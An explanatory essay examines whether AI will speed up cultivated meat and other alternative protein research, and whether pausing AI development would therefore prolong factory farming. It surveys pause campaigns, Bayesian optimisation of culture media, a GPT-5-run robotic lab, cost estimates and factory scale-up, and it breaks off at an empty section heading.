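# Alternative proteins and the case against pausing AI

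## What each movement wants, and the argument that divides them

Alternative proteins are foods made to replace meat, milk, eggs and other animal products. Many people who care about farmed animals see these foods as the most likely way to end factory farming, the large-scale, low-cost confinement of animals that supplies much of the world's meat. An AI pause is a halt or enforced slowdown in developing the most capable general AI systems, and people who fear that humans will lose control of such systems have campaigned for one since 2023. The two causes share supporters, especially in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to direct their money and effort to where they do the most good. The causes conflict over the expectation that AI will do much of the work of inventing cheap meat without animals. If it does, a pause could keep animals on factory farms for longer.

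### Meat without animals

Sentient Futures, which teaches courses on AI and animals, says the aim of alternative proteins is to make animal agriculture obsolete with products that are "tastier, cheaper, and more convenient". Decades of advocacy have not achieved this. Part of the appeal is that people can buy a burger because it is cheaper, whatever they think about cattle.

Companies make alternative proteins in three ways. Makers of plant-based products process crops such as soy, peas and wheat until they resemble meat or dairy. Fermentation companies use microbes; in precision fermentation, engineered microbes make one specific protein, such as a milk or egg protein, for use in food. Producers of cultivated meat (also called "lab-grown" or "clean" meat) grow it from animal cells in a vessel, without raising and slaughtering an animal. Its promoters hope for benefits beyond animal welfare.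 Bateman and Friedrich (2026), in *The Global Race to Reinvent Meat*, present it as a healthier and more efficient source of real meat that could soon reshape global supply chains.

Animal advocates, though, value sales only as a means to displacement, the reduction in conventional animal production caused by selling alternatives. If a vegetarian eats a cultivated nugget instead of a bean burger, the nugget displaces no animal production.

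Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026) describes how cultivated meat is made. Producers take a small sample of cells from an animal and establish a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory without losing the properties the producer wants. The cells live in a culture medium, a liquid that supplies their nutrients and contains growth factors, proteins that signal cells to grow, divide or specialise into a particular tissue. Producers used to get growth factors from fetal bovine serum, an extract from the blood of unborn calves, which is expensive, varies from batch to batch and keeps production dependent on animals. At least six companies now have approval for products made without it. The cells multiply inside a bioreactor, a sterile steel vessel whose operator controls the temperature, oxygen and flow of medium, and clears lactate and ammonia before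 these wastes poison the culture. Producers may then turn the cells into muscle and fat. To reproduce the structure of a particular cut, they can grow the cells on a scaffold, a framework that the cells cling to.

Cultivated meat gets most of the attention in arguments about AI, and there is a reason for that. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on animal welfare among other causes, chose it as a case study because it lags behind the other alternative proteins and faces more unsolved technical problems. Plant-based burgers are already in supermarkets. If a large dose of machine intelligence is going to turn something that does not work commercially into something that does, cultivated meat is the obvious candidate. (It also has troubles of a less technical sort, including a collapse in investment and outright bans.)

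### What pause advocates ask for

Three terms for very capable AI recur in this debate, and people use them loosely. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Lewis Bollard, who leads farm animal welfare grantmaking at a large philanthropic funder, sets a higher bar in *What could AI mean for animals?*, defining AGI as AI that can outdo humans in all cognitive tasks. The heads of AI companies disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In an interview published by CMSWire, the interviewer said Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted everyone to accept that AGI was already past and move on to superintelligence, an idea that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind flatly rejected.

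Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition concerns effects, so an AI that was brilliant but that nobody put to work would not qualify. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. The differences matter because hopes for meat mostly attach to AGI or transformative AI, while some demands for a halt attach only to superintelligence and others to anything beyond the present frontier. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time.)

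The first widely noticed demand was modest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market.

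Later demands had no end date. PauseAI (2024), a grassroots campaign group, proposed that nobody train a model stronger than GPT-4 until developers know how to make such models safe and democratic institutions can control them. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers are in a "blind race" and that a pause would allow time to find safe methods and write the right regulations. Holly Elmore, who runs the group's American branch, asks for "an indefinite global pause" in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She rejects proposals to wait for the ideal moment because nobody knows at what point AI would become catastrophic, and anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem. She would stop campaigning if researchers solved safety, but she thinks fifty years of work without progress would make the case for never building such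 systems clearer.

This detail is important for farmed animals because one can at least bound the harm of a six-month pause, while the harm of a pause that ends when a condition holds depends on how hard AI safety turns out to be. Elmore acknowledges that nobody knows how hard that is.

The demand with the most support has a narrower target. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. More than 71,000 people have signed. The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to national security and human extinction. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, goes further and proposes an international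 treaty, with a body to monitor AI development and enforce bans on large-scale training.

Few pause advocates dislike technology as such. PauseAI describes most of its members as techno-optimists who had been excited about what AI could do for humanity and found the risk hard to accept. The *Statement* opens by acknowledging that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. So it is consistent to support a pause and also want AI to help make cultivated meat. The dispute is over whether AI can provide that help if no one builds the most capable systems.

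### The argument against a pause

Spelled out, the case that a pause would be bad for farmed animals needs five premises:

1. AI speeds up the research that alternative proteins need.
2. Better products displace animal farming.
3. AI does not help conventional farming as much as it helps the alternatives.
4. A pause would stop the AI that matters for this research.
5. Nothing else about a pause outweighs the delay.

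The conclusion is that someone who gives great weight to farmed animals should oppose a pause, or at least decline to support one.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are matters of degree, and their uncertainties multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers that are not especially pessimistic, that AI would bring a competitive product forward by ten years, that a pause would forfeit half of that gain, and that the product would displace a third of animal farming. The pause would then add the equivalent of a third of five years, or a bit under two years, of farming at today's scale. That is still an enormous number of animals, but it is a sixth of what one would get by assuming that AI ends farming ten years early and that a pause forfeits the whole gain.

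Premise 3 is different because the conclusion reverses if it fails badly enough. If AI lowered the price of chicken faster than it improved the substitutes, a pause would spare animals, and the argument would favour one. The most natural reason to believe the premise is Bollard's, that the animals themselves always limit how efficient factory farming can get, while an AI that starts from cells has far more freedom to design. But Rethink Priorities points out that conventional producers have more data, capital and infrastructure with which to use the same tools, and calls the net effect on displacement ambiguous.

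Premises 1 and 4 also have to be about the same AI. Much of the existing evidence for premise 1 concerns narrow scientific models, which are built for one kind of task, such as predicting a protein's structure. PauseAI says that it does not target narrow systems. If those are the tools that help, premise 1 may be true and premise 4 false. The defender can reply that the help worth having will come from AGI, which a pause would clearly delay. But then the evidence from today's tools no longer directly supports premise 1, and the defender has to forecast how a much more capable system would affect meat, the livestock industry and everything else at once.

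Premise 5 is the hardest to defend. Pause advocates think that without a pause, humans may go extinct or permanently lose control of AI, and an animal advocate needs a view about what either outcome would mean for animals before calling the delay decisive.

The sections that follow test these premises.

### Who makes the argument

Hardly anyone states all five in a row, even among animal advocates and accelerationists (people who want AI development to go faster). No organisation appears to campaign against a pause on this ground. Only part of the argument circulates, namely that AI will "solve cultivated meat", so there is no great need to worry about farmed animals as long as AI does not kill everyone.

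The best-known instance is a question the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Bollard at the start of an August 2025 interview, which was whether his work amounted to making conditions more tolerable "until AI solves this problem for us". Patel did not mention a pause, so listeners have to infer that postponing AI would also postpone the solution. Bollard did not accept the premise. He answered that better technology might make farming more intensive, and that even excellent substitutes would meet cultural and political barriers.

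Seth Green, a researcher on meat consumption who recounts the exchange in *Linkpost: AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, is blunter. He asks whether anything has ever gone from everywhere to nowhere in ten years. Yet he comes closer than most animal advocates to regretting restraints on AI. He expects a few fatal accidents to bring strict regulation, as happened with nuclear power, and says this will make him sad, because if AI can transform the material and organic sciences, he wants to see it unleashed. He does not go from this general enthusiasm for technology to argue that animals would benefit from not pausing AI. He doubts that AI will get far enough in his lifetime for the question to guide his work.

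Other advocates hold much stronger versions of premise 1. The post *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) gives a more than 20% chance that transformative AI will deliver, within about fifteen years, a technological roadmap for clean meat that competes on price, taste and convenience. Its author expects most current work on speeding up the technology to be negligible compared with what AI will do. If so, a pause would delay nearly all the progress that matters, which would strongly support the argument against pausing. The post does not make that argument. It advises the movement on when to spend its money and which barriers it can work on now, and its title denies that the technology will be enough. Its author is also unsure about premise 3, since AI may make traditional farming cheaper too.

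*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* similarly offers the bold forecast that AI could make cultivated meat significantly cheaper than conventional animal products "within the next few years". It also lists PauseAI among the movements where an animal advocate's skills might be useful. Evidently someone can hope AI will deliver cheap cultivated meat and still consider a pause campaign a reasonable place to work.

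Accelerationists tend to argue in general terms, without mentioning meat. For example, the post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares people today with ancestors who lost the world they knew in exchange for material progress, and welcomes that trade. Cheap cultivated meat would presumably be part of the progress. A commenter replied that even if basic AI intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year as people adapted existing AI to robotics and other uses. Although the reply isn't about meat, it bears directly on premise 4, because food companies and laboratories could also keep finding uses for existing systems during a pause.

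The heads of AI companies have promised very little about meat. The clearest example is *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He predicts that powerful AI, which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, usually new ways to measure living things or intervene in them, drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks enough additional talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, but he does not expect a hundredfold gain, because cells take days or weeks to grow and experiments need repeating.

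Lab-grown meat appears much later in the essay, in a passage on climate change within a section on economic development and poverty. Amodei lists it with carbon removal and clean energy among technologies that AI should improve, and says it would reduce reliance on "carbon-intensive factory farming". He does not give animal welfare as a reason, or draw any conclusion from lab-grown meat about how fast AI should advance.

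His more careful remarks elsewhere in the essay are another reason not to rely much on the mention. The forecast of a compressed century covers biology and medicine, and Amodei thinks medicine is unusual because doctors generally get to use a drug once it works, while many other working technologies run into social obstacles. He adds that individuals usually adopt consumer technologies in the end, and that the technologies societies truly hamper, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Cultivated meat could fit either description, because individuals choose whether to buy it but legislators decide whether it can be sold.

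Altman also predicted, in a tweet Bollard quotes, that "someday eating meat is going to get cancelled" and that people will look back on it with horror. He was predicting a change in morals, and he mentioned no product or date. Bollard reviewed the missions and principles of six leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that none mentioned animals. Advocates who expect the companies to deliver cheap cultivated meat are therefore relying on a general expectation about science, without a commitment from anyone to work on the problem.

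### How the argument could work as a wedge

An argument that few people make can still affect politics if it reaches the right audience. The campaign against superintelligence depends on broad support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the *Statement*'s signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon had also signed. People with such different politics can support the same campaign because they have to agree on only one demand, and none of them expects to give up much for it.

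Animal advocates look like natural recruits to the pause coalition. They know how to pressure companies, and the transformative AI post recommends applying that experience to AI campaigns. They also have their own reasons to distrust an industry that proposes to reshape the world before the public has agreed to it, and some of them already favour a pause for the animals' sake. The argument about meat separates them from the rest of the coalition because it gives them a reason, which other members don't share, to worry that a pause would harm their cause. The coalition could lose their support even if they never oppose a pause, because an organisation whose staff disagree about whether a pause would prolong factory farming will probably avoid the subject.

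Coalitions of this sort are fragile because their members share one demand but otherwise want different things. A critic answering *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* complains that many in the group try to gather every opponent of AI work, from neo-Luddites to ethicists with a social justice bent. An argument aimed at one of these allies can weaken the coalition even if it doesn't affect the others. A company that wanted to block a pause could point to cultivated meat without spending anything on it, though no company appears to have tried.

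It is less clear how many advocates the argument could persuade. People who share Green's expectation that AI will transform little in the coming decades wouldn't expect a pause to delay a breakthrough, and people who think superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone have no reason to count on its products. The argument is strongest for people who expect AI to become powerful within a few years, stay under human control, and be allowed by those in control to compete with the meat industry.

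## How AI speeds up alternative protein research

Much alternative protein research involves searching through far more recipes than anyone could test. A typical culture medium has 20 to 50 ingredients. Even 14 ingredients at three concentrations each allow about 4.8 million media, and finding out whether cells grow in any one of them takes days. AI can shorten the search by choosing more informative experiments, and it can do some of the planning and analysis between experiments. Most measured results concern culture media. There are plausible tools for protein design, large bioreactors and taste, but food companies have published hardly any results.

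### Choosing a culture medium

The conventional way to improve a medium is design of experiments. Researchers draw up a list of recipes in advance, varying several ingredients at once in a pattern that lets them separate the effects afterwards. The weakness is that early results do not change the list. If the first ten recipes show that a high dose of some ingredient kills the cells, the remaining high-dose recipes are still on the plan. Bayesian optimisation picks each batch using the results so far:

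1. The laboratory tests a handful of varied recipes and records how well the cells grow.
2. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, fits those results. For any untested recipe it gives a predicted growth, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is larger for recipes unlike anything in the data.
3. An acquisition function, a formula that combines μ and σ into one score, ranks the untested recipes.
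4. The laboratory tests the recipes with the highest scores, adds the results to the data and returns to step 2, until growth stops improving or the money runs out.

Parsaee, Stahn and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media*, give the formula for a common acquisition function, expected improvement:

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

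Here b is the best growth so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal curve. Suppose b is 1.05, recipe A has a predicted growth of 1.10 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and recipe B has a predicted growth of 1.00 with an uncertainty of 0.40. A scores about 0.05 and B about 0.14, so the laboratory would test B first, even though its predicted growth is below the current best. B might turn out to be much better, and even a failure would reduce the uncertainty about similar recipes.

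The best-known application to cultivated meat comes from the University of California, Davis. In *Multi-information source Bayesian optimization of culture media for cellular agriculture*, Cosenza, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) varied 14 ingredients in a medium for C2C12 cells, a line of mouse muscle cells that grows easily in the laboratory. Their model combined cheap dye tests, which take three days and work on many small samples at once, with a more expensive test that gives a better idea of long-term growth. For that test, the researchers counted the cells after three days, moved them to a new plate and counted them again three days later.

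After 81 experiments, Bayesian optimisation had produced a medium that grew 181% more cells than a standard commercial one at a similar cost. A conventional design took 133 experiments and produced a medium that was about a quarter cheaper than the commercial one but grew 14% fewer cells. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of Bayesian optimisation, because the conventional design relied on only one of the dye tests and so had worse measurements as well as a less adaptive plan. The winning medium also contained 10.1% fetal bovine serum, about as much as the commercial one, which rules it out for meat intended to be slaughter-free.

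Cosenza, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Bayesian algorithm automatically discovers low-cost high-growth serum-free media*, adapted the mouse cells to live without serum, then searched for cheap, productive media in twelve batches of fifteen experiments. One medium produced 23% more growth than the control and cost less. The abstract puts its cost at 62.5% of the control's, but the relative costs later in the paper, 0.09 against 0.24, work out at 37.5%, so 62.5% may be the saving. The medium used a third as much FGF2, the growth factor that dominated the cost of the ingredients. The most productive medium grew 184% more cells than the control and cost 71% more.

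These media kept the mouse cells growing through five rounds of replating, but none of the best ones did so for cattle muscle stem cells. A beef company could therefore reuse the method but probably not the recipe, and it might have to search again after any large change to its cells.

Simulations suggest that the saving in experiments was not peculiar to one laboratory. Parsaee and colleagues fitted statistical models to six published datasets and used them to generate artificial sets of 200 recipes. They then hid the best recipe in each set and counted how many tests various methods needed to find it. When the methods tested one recipe at a time, conventional designs needed two to three times as many tests as Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process. The gap narrowed on rougher and noisier problems, but Bayesian optimisation often succeeded within 16 to 70 tests, while conventional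 designs generally took 80 to 120 or more. The ranking was the same on all six datasets, though the exact ratio may not hold in practice because simulations leave out some of the mess of real laboratory plates.

*Accelerating cell culture media development using Bayesian optimization-based iterative experimental design* (Narayanan, Hinckley and colleagues, 2025) reports larger ratios, with 3 to 30 times fewer experiments than standard designs. This evidence is weaker because the researchers calculated how many experiments the standard designs would need instead of running those experiments.

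None of this takes much computing. Cosenza and colleagues ran their 2023 search on a desktop workstation, and in the simulations by Parsaee and colleagues, optimisers that used neural networks did worse than those with the simpler Gaussian process. (This will matter for the question of which AI a pause would stop.)

Researchers also keep finding better media without machine learning. *A repurposing screen of 29 media mixtures* describes how Skrivergaard and colleagues screened 32 combinations of growth factors and supplements on cattle, pig and mouse muscle cells. Using ordinary statistics, they narrowed these to four essential supplements that supported growth at least as well as serum. So AI's contribution should be measured against the progress the field was already making.

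### Designing proteins and the microbes that make them

Some growth factors break down quickly in a bioreactor kept at body temperature. A more stable version would last longer, so producers could use less of it. To design one, researchers start from the protein's amino acid sequence. A model such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape into which a sequence folds, and other models propose changes to the sequence and estimate which would make the protein more stable. Researchers still have to make the shortlisted proteins in microbes, heat them, and check that animal cells respond to the ones that stay intact. The same approach could produce edible proteins for scaffolds, or a plant protein that sets like egg white.

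Rethink Priorities found no paper or public announcement in which a cultivated meat company reported using AlphaFold or AlphaProteo, a related DeepMind model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target. Growth factors have become much cheaper anyway, because producers now make them in larger quantities and to food standards. Drug makers, who used to be the only buyers, needed tiny amounts at an extreme purity that food doesn't require.

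In precision fermentation, researchers try to make a microbe produce more of the protein they want. They can change the microbe's own genes, the gene they inserted for the protein, or what they feed it. They can use a model to choose which changes to try next, based on the results of earlier attempts. Narayanan and colleagues did this with the feed of *Komagataella phaffii*, a yeast that companies use to make food proteins. They varied the amounts of glycerol and methanol and chose an additional carbon source from a long list. Their test proteins were medical. Output per unit of yeast rose 2.5-fold for a viral protein, and 1.5-fold or 2-fold for human serum albumin, depending on the standard feed used for comparison. For an antibody, it tripled against one standard feed but did not rise significantly against the other. The best feed was different for each protein.

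The review *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* describes a similar result for bacteria. Yoshida and colleagues tested 81 media with 31 ingredients, trained a neural network on the results and searched its predictions for better recipes. The best new medium gave 1.4 times the output of the best original one. Gains of this size are useful to a company, but one such gain would not make an uncompetitive product cheap.

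The most ambitious experiment used a general-purpose language model. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this process, the contents of broken-open bacteria make a protein from a DNA template, with no living cells involved. GPT-5 proposed recipes in plates of 78, and software rejected any plate that the robots could not prepare. The robots mixed the rest and usually incubated them for about 20 hours, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next round. In six months the team completed six rounds. (The paper counts 29,527 recipes in one place and 36,000 in another.)

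The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, against $698 in the best earlier work, a cut of 40%. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. How much of that one should credit to GPT-5 is unclear, for several reasons:

- The $698 comes from an earlier paper by another group. The team did not run that recipe alongside its own.
- The largest jump came in the fourth round. Before it, the human researchers had switched to a different DNA template and improved the way they prepared the bacterial extract. At the same point they gave GPT-5 internet access and the earlier group's paper.
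- The extract and the DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The standard protocol put less of both into every reaction, so most of the fall in cost per litre did not depend on GPT-5's choices. (Keeping the yield up with less of both is still an achievement.)

The protein was also fluorescent, and laboratories use it because it is easy to measure. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached levels visible on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein in one system and that people had to oversee the work.

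At $422 a gram, or $422,000 a kilogram, this method is far too expensive for making food. The experiment is relevant to food because it shows that a general model can plan thousands of biological experiments with few blunders. The team found serious design errors in only two of 480 plates. GPT-5 also suggested several useful ingredients before it had access to the paper that established their value. A newer model would presumably plan better, but the incubation would take as long.

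### Predicting bioreactors, taste and texture

The same experiment is a small example of why biological results do not scale up easily. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in a small tube but 0.29 when the same volume was placed in the wells of a plate, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the plate. Cultivated meat producers face a much larger version of this problem when they move from vessels of a few litres to vessels of thousands. Mixing becomes uneven, some cells get too much oxygen and others too little, and stirring hard enough to fix this can tear animal cells apart.

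A digital twin is a computer model of a particular bioreactor and the cells in it. Its builders combine known physics with measurements from real runs, such as temperature, oxygen and cell counts, and machine learning can fill in relationships that nobody has worked out from theory. An operator can then simulate slower stirring or a different feed, and test only the promising options in a real bioreactor. The cultivated meat company Gourmey has built a digital twin of bird cells with DeepLife, a company that models cells, and says the results are informing commercial production. Rethink Priorities, which describes the project, gives no measured saving from it and notes that each increase in bioreactor size still requires real runs to check that the cells behave as expected.

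AI can also be used to monitor cell cultures, which is less ambitious but may produce results sooner. Hoxton Farms, a British producer of cultivated fat, has a model called BrightQuant that estimates cell density from ordinary microscope images. The usual methods are staining the cells, which costs money and can interfere with their growth, and taking samples from the bioreactor. Similar models could detect a failing or contaminated batch early enough to save it, though Rethink Priorities found no published case of a cultivated meat company using them for that.

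To predict taste, a model needs examples of foods with measured compositions and scores from a panel of tasters, so it can learn to estimate the scores from the measurements. Developers can then screen many formulations on a computer and cook only a few. Models can learn to predict texture the same way, with hardness and other physical measurements among the inputs. For plant-based meat, the inputs can also include the settings of the extruder, the machine that heats protein and forces it through a die to give it a fibrous structure.

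Few such paired examples exist. NECTAR, an initiative on the taste of alternative proteins, is collecting them for plant-based products and building tools to predict how changes in formulation affect taste and feel. For cultivated meat, Rethink Priorities found early academic work on using AI to improve taste, but no company doing so. It also cites Weinstock, who argues that AI will not be able to predict human taste perception and that the industry should stick with human panels. NECTAR's data should eventually make it possible to test that.

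### What cheaper media do to the cost of meat

Culture media account for 55% to 95% of the operating cost of each unit of cultivated meat, according to estimates compiled by the Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins. *Low-cost food-grade alternatives for serum albumins in FBS-free cell culture media* puts their share of production costs above 95%. If AI halved the price of the medium and changed nothing else, operating cost would fall by 27.5% at the low end of the institute's range and 47.5% at the high end. A second halving would save less. At the low end, the medium would by then be 38% of the remaining cost, so halving its price again would cut that cost by 19%. Operating cost doesn't include the cost of building the factory.

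Claims about the current cost of culture media and cultivated meat are hard to compare. Rethink Priorities collected several. The most cited is Humbird's *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021), which modelled large-scale production. Lever VC, a venture capital firm, derived a price per litre of medium from Humbird's most optimistic case and compared it with companies' lower claims. Pasitka and colleagues (2024) published a peer-reviewed analysis of cultivated chicken, which the producer Believer Meats funded. Two other producers, Meatly and Clever Carnivore, have given their own figures.

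| Source | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Humbird | $37 per kg of meat, including $3 for growth factors | Model of an industry producing 100 million kg a year |
| Lever VC, on Humbird's best case | About $2.50 per litre of medium; $16–21 per kg of meat | Secondary reading; Humbird disputes some such readings |
| Pasitka and colleagues | $0.63 per litre of medium | Company-funded, peer-reviewed |
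| Meatly | £0.22 per litre, perhaps £0.015 at scale | Chief executive at a conference, March 2026 |
| Clever Carnivore | $0.07 per litre | Company's public claim |

Humbird also objects to comparing media by price per litre, because the cost of medium per kilogram of meat depends on both the price per litre and the number of litres used. With invented quantities, 20 litres of medium at $0.63 a litre would cost $12.60 per kilogram of meat, while 8 litres at $1 a litre would cost $8. A company could announce a record low price per litre without making its meat cheaper. Rethink Priorities could not verify most of the low figures, and the companies and investors behind them have an obvious reason to be optimistic.

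Even if the low figures are right, they are weak evidence that AI cuts costs. Clever Carnivore has credited AI with some of its savings but has given few details, and Rethink Priorities found little sign that AI has made inputs cheaper across the industry. The switch from drug-grade to food-grade ingredients explains at least some of the fall in costs.

### How much faster the research could go

AI makes some parts of research much faster and leaves others alone. If it speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

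1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If planning, analysis, reading and writing take up 60% of research time, AI makes them ten times faster, and waiting for cells to grow takes up the other 40%, research runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. Work that would have taken twenty years takes about nine. The 60% is an assumption, since Rethink Priorities says it has no good estimate of this share and nobody else seems to have published one. The result depends heavily on this share, with 30% giving a speed-up of 1.4 and 80% giving 3.6. Making AI faster still would add little. Even if AI did these tasks instantly, a 60% share would give a speed-up of only 2.5.

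AI could also reduce the waiting, by making some experiments unnecessary. If it halved the waiting time as well, the speed-up in the main example would rise from 2.2 to about 3.8. But the savings from Bayesian optimisation are savings in the number of experiments, and these do not translate directly into time. A laboratory with enough plates and staff can run a conventional design all at once, whereas Bayesian optimisation has to wait for one batch before it can choose the next. The 2023 search at Davis took twelve batches, each with some cell counts that needed six days, so it involved at least 72 days of growing cells one batch after another. What the method mainly saved was materials and labour. (For a small company that may be the more pressing constraint.)

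As AI makes planning and analysis easier, the bottleneck is likely to move to testing. Cultivated meat seems especially prone to this bottleneck, because researchers can answer many of its questions only by growing cells.

### Why the industry has little to show so far

The June 2026 study by Hannah Moulange and William McAuliffe for Rethink Priorities is the most direct attempt to find out how much of this the industry uses. They reviewed the AI tools that existed or were in development in April 2026 and judged how far each could help with the industry's main problems over about five years, assuming nobody builds AGI or transformative AI in that time. They read academic papers, industry reports and cost analyses, attended a conference, interviewed five experts and had specialists check a draft. The review was not systematic, so when they report finding no example of something, a company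 may still be doing it.

They think AI could help cultivated meat a great deal compared with other industries, because so many of its problems are well-defined and have measurable answers. They think AI is already helping somewhat with media, scale-up and running costs, but not yet with taste. AI is used far less than they think it could be, which they blame on scarce data, company secrecy, lack of money and a small workforce. They are less hopeful about AI's effect on factories, bans and buyers.

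They treat the lack of open data as the most limiting of these constraints. Very little public data exists on how cells from farmed species respond to different media, how they behave in larger vessels, or how any of this affects taste. Parsaee and colleagues found no public dataset on media for edible cell lines, so they used human cells and laboratory muscle cells instead. The shortage also affects newer methods. *FGSS-BO* (2026) combines language models with Bayesian optimisation, and one of its tests uses 209 rows of data from the Davis work on mouse cells. In that test, the program proposes a medium and receives the recorded result for the nearest recipe in the table. The score does not include the cost of the medium. Several experts told Rethink Priorities that the modelling would often be fairly easy with open datasets.

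Companies have their own data, but they treat cell lines, media recipes and process settings as trade secrets. Each newcomer probably repeats experiments that have already failed elsewhere. Secrecy also makes the industry's use of AI hard to judge from outside. Employees were reluctant to talk to Rethink Priorities about it, which could mean AI is giving their companies an advantage or the companies hardly use it. Companies short of investors have good reason to publicize a breakthrough, but they can do so without saying what part AI played.

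Their public announcements do not settle the matter. Magic Valley, an Australian producer, predicts that working with the AI company Pythag Tech will lower its production costs and shorten development. In October 2026 Pythag raised $4.25 million to expand its own system, which uses models to choose laboratory experiments on media, cell lines and production conditions, then trains them on the results. According to PPTI News' *Pythag Tech raises US$4.25 million to tackle cultivated meat’s production costs*, the company calls its dataset the industry's most diverse and highest-quality. It did not disclose the dataset's size or range of cell types, or report any measured reduction in cost or research time. Pythag plans to license the production processes it develops, so it has little reason to give the data away.

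Some funders are trying to fill the gap. The Bezos Earth Fund has paid for a hub that will offer open data and AI tools for cultivated meat, and Food System Innovations, a nonprofit, is funding open datasets for alternative proteins more broadly. Shared data may be less useful than they hope, because results from one laboratory or cell line often don't carry over to another. The Davis media, for example, failed on cattle cells.

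The GPT-5 experiment suggests another way around the data shortage, which is to pay for enough laboratory time to produce the data. GPT-5 began with no experimental data, and the robots produced almost 150,000 data points in six months. If so, the deeper shortage is of money. Data on animal cells would take longer and cost more to produce than data from cell-free reactions, which finish overnight. A better model would get more out of each experiment, so Rethink Priorities expects open data to become more valuable as AI improves. But better models also need data to be useful. As long as hardly anyone is paying for the experiments, a pause in AI development would take less away from cultivated meat than the abilities of the newest models suggest.

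## The obstacles between a working product and fewer farmed animals

Suppose the experiments are funded and succeed, and a company has a cell line that grows well, a cheap medium and a chicken fillet that tasters like. Before this helps any chickens, the company still has to finance and build a factory and get permission to sell the fillet, and people who would otherwise have bought chicken have to choose it. Legislators may ban it anyway. Today's AI can help with parts of this, but much less than it helps with designing a medium.

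### Building the factories

Very little equipment exists for growing animal cells in bulk. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that supplying about 0.3% of projected world meat production in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's entire bioreactor capacity. The estimate assumes current cell productivity, which is improving. At the same ratio, supplying 10% of the world's meat would take roughly 370 to 1,500 times the industry's capacity, and still 37 to 150 times if productivity rose tenfold.

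The vessels used to grow cultivated meat are getting cheaper. Some food companies have started designing their own instead of buying the equipment drug makers use, which costs more because it has to be extremely sterile. Meatly tested a 320-litre bioreactor that cost £12,500, when a typical one can cost £250,000. Vow, an Australian company that sells cultivated quail, had former SpaceX engineers build a 20,000-litre vessel for under $1 million. Vow says this was 80% cheaper than a similar off-the-shelf vessel, according to the Good Food Institute's annual survey of cultivated meat, *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026). Vow's Sydney plant is the largest in operation, but it can make at most a few hundred tonnes of quail a year. Most companies still use vessels of less than 1,000 litres.

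Believer Meats' much larger plant in North Carolina had a capacity of 12,000 tonnes a year and cost $154 million, about 11% more than the company first projected. In October 2025 the US Department of Agriculture granted the inspection approval the plant needed to start operating. By December the company had filed for bankruptcy, after allegedly failing to pay $34 million in construction bills.

Believer's $154 million plant would add only about $2 per kilogram to the cost of its meat, if the expense were spread over ten years of full production with a 10% annual cost of capital. But a company has to raise the money before the plant can open, and then sell nearly everything the plant makes. World meat production is more than 350 million tonnes a year. Producing 0.3% of that, about a million tonnes, would take nearly ninety plants the size of Believer's, which would cost around $14 billion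 at the same price per plant. GFI counts $3.4 billion of investment in cultivated meat companies since 2016, for all purposes.

Rethink Priorities looked for cases of AI reducing the cost of cultivated meat factories and found none. The savings at Meatly and Vow seem to have come from engineers' decisions about materials and sterilisation. AI could help plan a factory's layout or supply chain, and robotic welding might eventually make vessels cheaper, but that is speculation. Cultivated meat companies would also compete with drug makers and precision fermentation companies for many of the same engineers and steel fabricators, and drug makers can usually pay more.

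### Finding the money

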